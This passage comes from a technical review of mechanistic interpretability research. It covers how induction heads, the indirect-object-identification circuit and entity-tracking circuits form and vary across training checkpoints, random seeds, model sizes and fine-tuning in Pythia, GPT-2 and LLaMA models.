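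|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vera | nothing | no |
| 2 | Holt | "comes after Vera" | yes |
| 3 | met | "comes after Holt" | no |
| 4 | Sam | "comes after met" | no |
| 5 | . | "comes after Sam" | no |
| 6 | Vera | "comes after the full stop" | no |

The induction head sits in a later layer. At position 6 it forms its query from the current token, "Vera", and its keys from the information in the third column. Only the key at position 2 matches, so the head attends to "Holt" and copies it, which raises the logit of "Holt" as the next token. The circuit does not depend on what the tokens are, so it also works on random sequences.

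A one-layer model cannot do this. In the first layer, the residual stream at "Holt" contains only that token and perhaps its position, so the key there has no information about the previous token.

At least one other mechanism, which works with positions, gives the same result. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of it in GPT-2. The earlier head acts at the second "Vera", attends to the first one and copies its position, 1. The induction head then shifts this position forward by one and attends to position 2. The models that Olsson and her co-authors trained do not add positions to the residual stream, so they can only use the first mechanism.

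Their definition of an induction head covers both mechanisms because it specifies only behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the attended token's logit (copying). Two models can therefore both have induction heads by this definition but compute the match differently.

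### The abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers at many checkpoints. The smallest had one layer and no MLPs, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They defined in-context learning as a model's improvement in prediction as it reads more of a text, and measured it by how much lower the model's loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. Loss, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next.

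In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there until training ended. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve has a bump there. The one-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

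Two changes that happen together may have a common cause, so the researchers also intervened on the architecture. They gave each head a trainable number σ between 0 and 1 that mixes each position's key with the key before it:

k′(j) = σ · k(j) + (1 − σ) · k(j − 1)

This makes the previous-token head unnecessary, since the key at "Holt" now contains information about "Vera". With this change, one-layer models did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier.

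The strongest evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads. In small models with MLPs, removing induction heads also reduced it, but attention layers and MLPs interact there, so the ablations do not settle how much of the total is due to the heads. The team had no ablations for its full-scale models. Its own grading of the evidence reflects this:

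| Claim about induction heads | Small, no MLPs | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The timing is also less precise for the large models, because the researchers had only 14 or 15 checkpoints of each. They suggest an alternative explanation, that models may learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at the same time.

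The 34 models vary in size, in whether they have MLPs and in their training data, but the team trained each one only once. In one unexplained result, removing an induction head from the six-layer model with MLPs had the opposite of the usual effect on in-context learning. Without a retrained copy, nobody can tell whether this is typical of six-layer models or specific to that run.

### Previous-token heads in nine seeds at four sizes

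Trott tested the training seed directly, using the earlier half of the circuit. He took all nine available seeds of Pythia at 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, 36 models in all. He examined each at 16 checkpoints, most of them from the first 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The models read ten English stories of about 1,000 words each, and for every head he calculated the average attention from a token to the one before it. For a sentence of n tokens this is

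R = (1 / (n − 1)) · Σᵢ a(i, i − 1), with i running from 2 to n

A perfect previous-token head scores 1. For each model at each checkpoint, Trott took the highest score of any head. The scores were very similar across stories, so the choice of text adds little noise to the comparison between seeds.

In all four model sizes, the highest score began to climb at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models, with the logarithm of the training step as its only input, accounted for 95 per cent of the variance. Trott also correlated the trajectories of every pair of models. The average correlation was 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes.

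Correlations this high are easier to reach than they may seem, because all the curves start low and end high. For example, if attention jumped from zero to its final value at the 12th of 16 checkpoints in one model and at the 11th in another, the correlation would still be 0.87, even though each checkpoint at this stage comes after twice as much training as the one before. Correlation also ignores height, so a curve half as high as another can correlate perfectly with it. The correlation of 0.95 therefore doesn't rule out real differences between model sizes. Trott found that in larger models, previous-token attention started to rise slightly earlier, rose more steeply and peaked higher.

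The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers, and later layers paid less attention to the previous token on average. The results on position also changed when Trott used a different measure, dividing a head's attention to the previous token by its attention to the current one, but the results on timing did not. A difference of one layer may not matter for the induction circuit, since the previous-token head only has to be in an earlier layer than the induction head.

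Trott measured where heads attend but did not ablate or patch any of them, so he calls them "putative". A head's attention pattern does not always match its effect on the output. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that attend to the right token for induction but lower its logit. The seed experiment therefore shows only that an attention pattern recurs across seeds on a regular schedule.

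This timing fits what is known about induction heads, the other half of the circuit. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tracked induction heads through training in seven Pythia models of different sizes, with one run per size, and found that they also appeared at around step 1,000. Pythia models have seen about 2 billion tokens by that step. In the small models that Olsson's team trained at Anthropic on other data, induction heads formed abruptly at a similar point, after roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens.

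### Why the circuit forms so reliably

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied how the circuit forms in two-layer transformers with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. Each training sequence has the form A 0 B 1 A, where A and B are images of handwritten characters and the digits are labels. The model must give the last image's label, here 0. The labels are random in every sequence, so the model can only find the answer in the context. At first it learned to guess between the two labels in the sequence, which gives 50 per cent accuracy. After a long plateau, accuracy rose quickly to almost 100 per cent as induction heads formed.

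To find out which parts have to be in place, the researchers used a method that they call clamping. They fixed part of the computation at its ideal result from the first step of training and observed how quickly the network learned the rest. This separated the circuit into three parts:

- attending to the previous token and copying it forward, which is the work of the previous-token head;
- matching the induction head's query with the right key;
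- copying the label at the matched position to the output.

With the first two parts clamped, the network's copying improved smoothly, without a plateau. Other researchers had mostly focused on matching and assumed that copying was easy.

A simplified version of the researchers' toy model shows why the three parts produce a plateau when the network learns them together. Let the numbers a, b and c stand for the strength of each part, and let the loss be ½(1 − abc)², which is zero when all three equal 1. Training changes a at a rate proportional to

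(1 − abc) · bc

If all three start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. If b and c are clamped at 1, it is 0.9, or about 90 times as high. Each part is nearly useless while the others are weak, so all three grow slowly at first and then speed each other up, which makes the circuit appear suddenly even though its parts improve gradually.

This explains the abruptness but not the reliability, since a circuit that needs three parts at once might be expected to fail often. The reliability is probably due partly to redundancy. All eight heads in the second layer developed some induction-like behaviour. The strongest reached 98 per cent accuracy on its own, and the other seven together reached about 98 per cent without it. The researchers then retrained the network from the same initial weights with only one working head in the second layer, once for each of the eight heads. Every version learned the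 task, though later than the full network. Three heads in the first layer served as previous-token heads, and any one of them was enough to support at least one of the strongest induction heads.

If many heads can take each role, the circuit is likely to form somewhere, while small differences in the initial weights can decide which head leads. That would explain why function and timing are stable across seeds even though head indices are not. Singh and colleagues suggest that the heads may be racing to reduce the loss. The race is not simple, because the head that came second in the full network was the third slowest when each head was trained alone.

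They also ran a small test across training seeds. Networks from three seeds all formed induction circuits with several previous-token heads. The researchers then trained only the second layer of one seed, starting from its initial weights, on top of a fully trained first layer. It learned much faster when the first layer came from the same seed than when it came from either of the others. All three first layers carry out the same step, but they are not interchangeable because they write the result in different directions of the residual stream, and the second layer's initial weights are better suited to the first layer from its own seed.

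The training data affect each part of the circuit separately. Training on more kinds of character delayed the matching step, training on more labels delayed the copying step, and either change delayed the whole circuit.

Training data can also determine whether a model learns from context at all. Chan and colleagues (2022) found that in-context learning emerges most readily when the data contain many different classes and are bursty, meaning that an item tends to appear several times close together. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, obtained similar results and noted that natural language has these properties. A name that occurs once in a news article is likely to occur again in the next few paragraphs, so copying what followed it last time is a good guess. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) reports that, on bursty data,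 a two-layer circuit of a previous-token head and an induction head emerges in a single phase of learning.

Training on ordinary text favors the induction circuit in nearly every run, whatever the seed, so the circuit may not form as reliably across seeds and sizes in models trained on very different data.

### In-context learning can fade with further training

A circuit that forms early in training may not last. In the 2023 experiments, Singh and colleagues trained transformers, usually with 12 layers, on sequences of eight image-label pairs followed by one more image. Three of the pairs showed the same class of character as the final image. Unlike in the 2024 experiments, each class kept its label throughout training, so the model could label the final image either by copying the label from the context or by memorising which label belongs to which class. To distinguish between these strategies,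 the researchers randomly relabelled the classes as 0 or 1 in test sequences, so that only copying would work.

Accuracy on this test rose and then fell, while the training loss kept improving and the models slowly came to rely on memorisation. Chan and colleagues had stopped a similar experiment after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, whereas most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps. The researchers ran each new experiment with two training seeds and saw no qualitative difference, so the decline does not seem to be an accident of one run.

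Making the model deeper had no consistent effect. More classes slowed the decline. A wider residual stream also slowed it, which suggests that the two strategies compete for space in the stream. A moderately skewed distribution, with a few common classes and many rare ones, delayed both the rise and the decline, but in-context learning never appeared when the distribution was extremely skewed. A penalty on large weights was the most effective remedy, and at suitable strengths it prevented the decline for as long as the experiments ran.

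These experiments tracked behaviour without identifying the heads behind it. The paper suggests induction heads only as a possible mechanism, so it does not show that an induction circuit formed and then disappeared. Language models also differ from the models in these experiments because they constantly encounter new names and phrases that they cannot have memorised. In Pythia, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction scores levelled off or declined slightly after their early rise, while the ability to learn tasks from examples kept improving to the end of training. Their results give no evidence that this ability fades in language models within the usual length of training, although it might in a much longer run.

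### Whether induction heads drive in-context learning

It is well established that induction heads exist in many models, but this doesn't show that they are the main cause of in-context learning in large models. Researchers also use "in-context learning" in two senses. Olsson's team measured how much lower the loss is late in a text than early in it. Many other researchers mean few-shot learning, where the model has to carry out a task on a new input after seeing examples in the prompt. For instance, given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", it should answer "slow".

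Function-vector heads are a rival explanation for few-shot learning. Their outputs appear to represent the task, such as "give the opposite". If researchers average these outputs over many prompts for one task and add the average to the model's activations on a prompt without useful examples, the model often still does the task. To find such heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts. They scored each head by how much this raised the probability of the correct answer.

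They compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2. The top 2 per cent of each kind did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the other five. Induction and function-vector scores were still related. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and vice versa.

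Some of the strongest induction heads also carry function vectors, so ablating induction heads removes some function-vector heads too. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations for each type, sparing any head in the top 2 per cent for the other role. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing the remaining function-vector heads still reduced it considerably.

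In the smallest Pythia model, induction heads and function-vector heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, and the gap widened as models grew. Induction scores were similar at all sizes, and function-vector scores neither rose nor fell consistently, so a study that only checked whether each kind of head is present would have missed the change in their importance. Yin and Steinhardt take this change as evidence against strong universality. They had only one run of each model, so a difference between two particular sizes could be due to the seed, but a trend across many models is less likely to be due to chance.

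The results change again on the measure that Olsson's team used, the difference between early and late loss. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, though less clearly so in the largest models. The two groups were explaining different abilities, which accounts for much of the apparent conflict. Their results still differ for small models. Yin and Steinhardt found that below 160 million parameters, neither kind of head mattered more than random ones on this measure, whereas Olsson's team had its strongest causal evidence in small models. These experiments are not directly comparable, because the groups used different architectures and ablation procedures, and Yin and Steinhardt's procedure left in place the heads that scored highly in both roles.

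Trott treats the role of induction heads in in-context learning as a matter of debate. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) still take the older view in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describing induction heads as key to the ability to learn in context. Their survey of existing work did not formally assess the quality of the studies it covers, and it adds no new evidence on the question.

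Induction heads may also be an early stage in the development of function-vector heads. In Pythia, function-vector heads emerged at around step 16,000, long after induction heads. Many of them had scored highly on induction earlier in training and lost that behaviour as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never observed a change in the other direction. The head at a given index can thus change function during training, so a description that fits it at step 10,000 may be wrong at step 143,000.

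Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads, and that some models later replace induction with the more effective function-vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may carry out both functions at once, with induction scores falling only because the heads' attention is spread over more purposes. Removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does a lot of damage, which counts against this second explanation. However, the first conjecture does not explain why some function-vector heads never scored highly on induction during training. Yin and Steinhardt propose testing it directly by removing induction heads during training and seeing whether function-vector heads still develop.

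## The indirect object identification circuit across Pythia checkpoints and sizes

Indirect object identification is one of the most thoroughly studied behaviours in language models. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2023) traced the circuit behind it in GPT-2 Small. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) then looked for the same circuit in Pythia models of different sizes and followed it through training.

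### The three steps of the circuit

For the prompt "When Alice and Ben left the station, Ben handed the ticket to", the model has to find the name that occurs only once. The circuit does this in three steps:

1. At the second "Ben", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "Ben". Induction heads also respond to the repetition. Both add information to the residual stream that marks the name as repeated.
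2. At the last position, S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject", here Ben) pick up this information. Their output specifies which name occurs twice and where, and it makes the name-mover heads attend less to "Ben".
3. Name-mover heads, also at the last position, attend to "Alice" and copy it to the output. Copy-suppression heads attend to earlier words that the model already predicts strongly, and lower their logits.

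The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small are (7,3), (7,9), (8,6) and (8,10), and its name-mover heads include (9,9) and (10,0). Patching experiments by He and colleagues suggest that the S-inhibition step is important, since all three heads that GPT-2 Small needed to carry the answer are S-inhibition heads.

### Models, tasks and circuit extraction

Each Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints. One is the untrained model, ten come from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the rest come every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Each step uses about 2.1 million tokens, which makes 300 billion in total. Tigges and colleagues measured behaviour in models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but extracted circuits only from models up to 2.8 billion because of the compute required.

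They chose four tasks that even small models can learn:

| Task | Example prompt | Correct continuation | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | When Alice and Ben left the station, Ben handed the ticket to | Alice | 70 |
| Gendered pronoun | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | he | 70 |
| Greater-Than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | any number above 32 | 200 |
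| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are | 200 |

Each prompt has a corrupted partner that favours a different answer, for instance by repeating the other name or making "keys" singular. For the first two tasks, the team measured the difference between two logits. Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement have several right answers, so for these tasks the team subtracted the total probability of the wrong answers from the total probability of the right ones.

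Tigges and colleagues ranked edges with EAP-IG and searched for the smallest circuit, using at most 5 per cent of the edges, that kept at least 80 per cent of the full model's performance. This high threshold means the circuit probably contains most of the important components, but it doesn't guarantee all of them. They acknowledge that no definitive test of completeness exists. They also treat circuits from the earliest checkpoints as mostly meaningless, because the model cannot yet do the task.

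### Component types appear at similar points in training

To find when each type of head appears, the team scored every head in each circuit with tests from earlier research. For name-mover heads, the test takes the model's early representation of a name, passes it through the matrix that determines what the head copies, and checks whether the same name is among the five highest logits. The score is the proportion of names that pass. Another test identifies successor heads, which contribute to Greater-Than. These heads raise the logit of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday".

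In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, and successor heads at about the same time. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, while or just before the model got better at identifying indirect objects. Copy-suppression heads appeared in the same period, though how quickly they developed and how strong they became varied more between models.

The researchers added up the scores of all heads in a circuit and normalised each total across checkpoints. The resulting curves are good for comparing when a function develops in different models, but not how much of it each model has.

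Behaviour followed a similar schedule. All models except Pythia-70m reached about the same final performance, and beyond a certain size, larger models learned no faster. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned to identify indirect objects fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned at roughly the pace of Pythia-160m. Tigges and colleagues suggest that how quickly the necessary heads emerge may limit how quickly a model learns the task.

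They also connect the shared timing with the quantization model of neural scaling, a theory that models learn skills in order of how often the training data require them. All Pythia models train on the same dataset, so they would encounter each skill equally often. This explanation is plausible, but it limits what we can conclude about scale from the result. If the data determine the schedule, models trained on other text might acquire the same heads in a different order or at different times.

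### Heads that gain and lose a role

The same tests show much less stability in individual heads. In Pythia-160m, head (4,6) became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, so it had this role for less than a tenth of training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), following Tigges and colleagues' analysis, lists this model's name movers as (8,2), (8,10), (9,4) and (10,7). A researcher who mapped the circuit at 20 billion tokens would have included (4,6), which is not on that list.

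The Greater-Than circuit changed in a similar way. Head (5,9), the model's main successor head, lost its successor behaviour towards the end of training, while head (11,0) showed more of it. Both changes happened within a single training run, so differences in head numbering between runs cannot explain them.

Despite these changes, performance stayed roughly constant. The researchers suggest self-repair, in which other components compensate when one stops contributing, but they leave the mechanism to future work. One head strengthened as the other weakened, but this does not show that either change caused the other. Training could also have strengthened (11,0) for an independent reason and so made (5,9) redundant. Ablating each head at checkpoints around the transition would help distinguish these possibilities.

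### Testing whether the algorithm persists

The algorithm might stay the same even if the heads that carry it out change. Tigges and colleagues tested this by working out the circuit at the end of training, designing a score for each of its three steps, and then calculating those scores at earlier checkpoints.

The scores use path patching, which measures a head's effect through chosen later components. For instance, to measure how an S-inhibition head affects the answer through the name movers, a researcher first stores the model's activations on an original prompt and its corrupted version. She runs the original prompt again, but gives the S-inhibition head its output from the corrupted prompt, holds the other heads at their original values, and records how the name movers' activations change. Finally, she runs the original prompt with only those changed activations inserted and measures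 the logit difference.

She repeats this for every head that could affect the name movers. If e(h) is the effect of head h, and K is the set of heads that belong to the known type, the score for the step is

score = Σ |e(h)| over heads in K / Σ |e(h)| over all heads

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two S-inhibition heads change the logit difference by −0.9 and −0.4, and three other heads change it by −0.3, −0.2 and +0.2. The two S-inhibition heads account for 1.3 of the total absolute change of 2.0, a score of 65 per cent.

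The team computed the scores for models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, starting once the circuit contained all component types. It tested every later checkpoint of Pythia-160m and about a third of those of the larger models. The scores were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the final step, where name-mover and copy-suppression heads affect the output directly. No score shifted dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

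This is good evidence against a complete change of algorithm, because a step's score would have fallen if heads of an unfamiliar type had taken it over. But the test only detects the algorithm the researchers already knew. At a score of 50 per cent, half of the measured effect comes from heads they did not recognise. That half could change considerably, or a second mechanism could operate alongside the known one, without changing the score.

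The rules for recognising heads are also fairly loose. A name mover needs a copy score of only 10 per cent. For the first step, a head qualifies if either its induction score or its duplicate-token score is above average, though the researchers also inspected attention patterns by hand. If these two scores were independent and symmetrically distributed, three-quarters of all heads would pass the numerical test. Real scores probably include a few high values and many low ones, so fewer heads would pass. Even so, a score above 50 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing what a random selection of heads would score.

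The test for S-inhibition heads checks whether removing their positional signal makes the name movers attend less to the correct name and more to the repeated one. A head that steered attention towards the unrepeated name, instead of away from the repeated one, could produce the same result, because the two algorithms affect attention in almost the same way. Telling them apart would require examining the signal more closely.

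### Differences within the shared algorithm

One of the two exceptions the researchers found to the overall similarity is that the circuit in Pythia-160m lacks duplicate-token heads, which the circuits in other Pythia models have. Induction heads can also detect the repetition, so the circuit still performs the first step, but through a different mechanism.

Copy-suppression heads reduce performance in GPT-2 Small by lowering the logit of the correct name, but Tigges and colleagues found that they improve performance in Pythia. In Pythia, the model already predicts both names strongly before these heads act, and the heads mainly suppress the name that occurs more often, which is the wrong answer.

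Suppression in Pythia does not always help. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* lists head (9,5) in Pythia-160m as suppressing the correct name, alongside other heads that suppress the wrong one. A general description such as "attends to a word the model already predicts and suppresses it" fits both models but does not specify whether the head improves or worsens the answer.

The score for the final step may not reflect this difference. In the study's main text, a head counts only if ablating it reduces the logit difference, which would exclude harmful heads. The appendix, however, includes "negative name-mover heads" and uses the absolute values of effects. Under the appendix's rule, heads that raise or lower the logit difference by the same amount contribute equally, so a circuit in which suppression helps could have the same score as one in which it hurts.

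Tigges and colleagues are cautious about generalizing their results. They studied only tasks that small models can learn, and they expect that harder tasks, which allow more varied algorithms, may show different trends. They also used only the Pythia family, whose models share an architecture and training setup, and had no data on fine-tuning. The main study used one training run for each size, so it compared checkpoints and scales but not seeds.

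### How much circuits overlap and how large they are

The study also compared the circuits' components directly, by calculating the Jaccard similarity between each checkpoint's circuit and earlier circuits from the same model, then smoothing the results over time. Larger models had higher average overlap and fewer sudden changes, while Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m fluctuated most. Circuits for the pronoun task sometimes changed considerably even late in training. Each circuit's overlap with the one at the final checkpoint rose gradually over training, but components continued to enter and leave.

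Part of this turnover may be noise from circuit extraction, which Méloux and colleagues found to be considerable even in a fixed model. Tigges and colleagues do not report how much repeated extractions vary at one checkpoint, so their curves may reflect changes in the model, changes in the estimate, or both. But noise alone would not obviously explain why circuits are more stable in larger models, because Bayat Makou and colleagues found that repeated extractions generally agreed less in larger Pythia models.

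Circuits tended to contain more components in larger models. The researchers averaged the number of components over all checkpoints and correlated it with model size:

| Task | Correlation between circuit size and model size |
|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 0.9 |
| Indirect object identification | 0.72 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.72 |
| Gendered pronoun | 0.6 |

Tigges and colleagues interpret this as a diffusion of roles. In larger models, more heads take on the same function, and individual heads do not seem to become more specialised.

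The correlations are weaker evidence of a general trend than they appear, because each is based on only six models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. With six data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and only the one for Greater-Than does. Parameter count is also a poor guide to how many heads a model has. Pythia-410m has 384, but Pythia-1b has only 128, fewer than Pythia-160m, which has 144. Reporting circuit size as a share of available components would show whether circuits grow faster than the number of heads.

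Audits of four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models by He and colleagues allow a similar comparison. The researchers looked for the smallest sufficient set of heads on indirect-object prompts, with a threshold of 90 per cent, and patched heads only at the last position.

| Model size (billion parameters) | Certified range for the smallest set |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3–4 heads |
| 1.5 | 3–5 heads |
| 3 | 3–6 heads |
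| 7.6 | 2–7 heads |

The upper limits increase with model size, but all four ranges include both three and four, so the results are compatible with circuits that grow and with circuits that stay the same size. These sets also cover much less than Tigges and colleagues' circuits, because they leave out MLPs and everything before the last position.

### An early preference for the wrong name

The algorithm scores begin only once all component types are present, so they provide little information about how the circuit develops. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) examined this earlier period in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They measured how often the model gives the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one, so random guessing would score 50 per cent.

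All three models did worse than guessing for a time, then recovered to nearly perfect accuracy. Pythia-160m fell to 31.7 per cent at step 2,000, after about 4 billion tokens, while its loss on ordinary text continued to improve. Someone tracking only the loss would have missed the drop.

Dahiya and Blondin trace the decline to heads that copy the repeated name to the output. They identified heads that made the answer worse on one set of prompts, then tested them on new names and sentences by replacing each head's output at the last position with its average over prompts without a repeated name. In Pythia-160m, this raised the logit difference by 0.80, enough to cancel the average preference of 0.75 for the wrong name. The increases in the other two models were 0.29 and 0.38.

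This test shows that the heads are harmful, but not that they copy names. The researchers also changed only the information that these heads read from the first mention of the repeated name. The heads' contribution moved towards the substituted name, as expected if they copy whatever name they read there.

Suppression develops later. At the end of training, the most important suppressing head in Pythia-160m is (8,9). From the last position, it directs 93 per cent of its attention to the second mention of the repeated name, and it lowers that name's logit. That share was less than 1 per cent at step 2,000 but had reached 85 per cent by step 3,000, when accuracy was recovering.

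To test whether this change could account for the recovery, Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the final weights of the suppressing head into the early model, and did the same with the corresponding heads in the two larger models. The transplants closed 35 to 68 per cent of the gap between the early and final logit differences. However, suppression is not solely responsible for the final behaviour. When they replaced the output of (8,9) in the fully trained Pythia-160m with an average, accuracy was still 78 per cent. The equivalent figures for the larger models were 90 and 99 per cent.

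These results affect how to interpret Tigges and colleagues' timeline, because their copy score measures what a head would write if it attended to a name, not which name it attends to. A head can therefore score highly as a name mover while copying the wrong name. Head (4,6) reached its high score at about 4 billion tokens, near the point of lowest accuracy. It may be one of the harmful copying heads that Dahiya and Blondin found, but neither paper compares the two groups of heads. The presence of name-mover heads does not show that the model already uses the complete algorithm.

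### Other training seeds and model families

Dahiya and Blondin checked nine more Pythia-160m runs in which the training seed, the data order or the initial weights differed. Accuracy fell below 50 per cent in every run, with an average low point of 27.7 per cent, so the early preference for the wrong name is highly repeatable at this size. These comparisons cover only behaviour, so they do not show that each run ends with the same three-step circuit.

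The researchers also analysed the heads of a separately trained model with the same architecture and tokenizer. Its accuracy reached its lowest point at step 2,850, compared with step 2,000 in the official model. They selected 12 harmful heads instead of 21, and replacing these heads' outputs improved the logit difference by 0.18 instead of 0.80. Early copying recurred, but its timing and apparent strength differed.

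Two runs of GPT-2 Small from Stanford's Mistral project developed in a similar order. At step 1,500, information about the repeated name made the answer worse, and the head that would later become the suppressing head had almost no effect. By the end of training, both contributed to the correct answer. As expected, the suppressing heads had different indices in the two runs.

The five retrained GPT-2 models in He and colleagues' study come from the same project, so they are not an independent sample. But they provide more detail about which heads carry the answer. Each has exactly one pair of heads that switches the answer on more than 90 per cent of prompt pairs:

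| Model | Smallest set of heads | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 Small | (7,9), (8,6), (8,10) | 0.905 |
| Seed 21 | (8,4), (10,10) | 0.963 |
| Seed 49 | (8,0), (10,7) | 0.907 |
| Seed 81 | (8,7), (10,5) | 0.975 |
| Seed 343 | (8,6), (10,0) | 0.905 |
| Seed 777 | (8,7), (9,0) | 0.956 |

All five pairs combine a head in layer 8 with one in layer 9 or 10. The indices within the layer look arbitrary, and only seeds 81 and 777 share a head. This suggests that a head's layer is much more stable across seeds than its index within the layer. The layer-8 heads may be S-inhibition heads and the later ones name movers, but He and colleagues did not test what these heads attend to or copy. Their intervention at the last position also cannot detect the duplicate-token and induction heads, which act earlier in the prompt.

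Evidence from other models is less specific. In the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-1B, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at the second mention of the repeated name. This increased the logit difference by 0.04 early in training but reduced it by 5.1 at the end. Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters showed the same reversal. The second mention determines which name is correct, so any successful algorithm has to use it. Dependence on that position is therefore weak evidence for the full three-step circuit, and Dahiya and Blondin do not claim that all these models share a circuit.

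Head counts are also hard to compare between Pythia and newer model families, because heads are not always equally independent. Each Pythia head has its own queries, keys and values. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the models in *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026), the 14 heads in a layer have separate queries but share only two sets of keys and values.

Neither Dahiya and Blondin nor He and colleagues applied Tigges and colleagues' scores for the three steps to retrained copies. Applying them to the nine additional Pythia-160m runs would show whether all nine lack duplicate-token heads, as the official model does, or whether only the official model lacks them.

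## Entity tracking before and after fine-tuning, and state tracking across seeds

Fine-tuning leaves every head at the same index, so researchers can compare circuits before and after it without first matching heads. The most detailed such comparison concerns entity tracking, the ability to follow which properties belong to which things in a text. For example, given "The key is in Box C, the map is in Box R, the coin is in Box H. Box R contains the", a model should continue with "map".

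In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) used prompts like this with seven boxes, so picking one of the objects at random would be right 14 per cent of the time. The object comes before the box in the list but after it in the question. If both had the form "Box R contains the map", an induction head could answer by continuing the repeated phrase.

They compared Meta's LLaMA-7B with three models fine-tuned from it. Vicuna was fine-tuned on conversations shared by users, and Goat and FLoat on synthetic arithmetic problems. Goat was trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, while FLoat's training updated all the weights. Arithmetic training raised accuracy on the box task from 66 to 82 per cent, although the problems did not involve boxes.

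### The circuit in LLaMA-7B

The researchers found the circuit by path patching, working backwards from the output. For each of 300 prompts they made a second one with random objects, labels and question, and measured how patching one path from the second prompt changed the probability of the right answer:

score = (p(patched) − p(original)) / p(original)

For example, if the probability fell from 0.60 to 0.45, the score would be −0.25. They first collected the heads with the most negative direct effect on the output, then the heads that most affected those, and so on, which gave four groups of heads.

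| Group | Token where it acts | Heads | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value fetchers | Last token | 40 | Attend to the right object and copy it to the output |
| Position transmitters | Last token | 7 | Pass the object's position to the value fetchers |
| Position detectors | Box label in the question | 20 | Detect the object's position in the list |
| Structure readers | The same label in the list | 5 | Attend within their own clause; role unclear |

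The total of 72 counts a head once for each token at which it acts, and includes 67 different heads out of the model's 1,024. The circuit also keeps every MLP, so it describes how information moves between tokens but not what the MLPs do to that information.

Patching between prompts revealed the heads' roles. Suppose the original prompt asks about the first box in the list above, which contains the key, and the other prompt asks about the third of three boxes with different labels and objects. If patching a group of heads makes the model answer "coin", the object in the original prompt's third box, those heads must carry the position "third", because "coin" is the wrong answer to both prompts. Patching the position detectors and transmitters had this effect.

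### What survived fine-tuning

Prakash and colleagues then kept the same 72 entries in each fine-tuned model and replaced the output of all other heads with an average.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, base circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat | Arithmetic, LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
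| FLoat | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size almost never gave the right answer in any of the models. The groups also kept their roles, and the value fetchers became better at retrieving the object.

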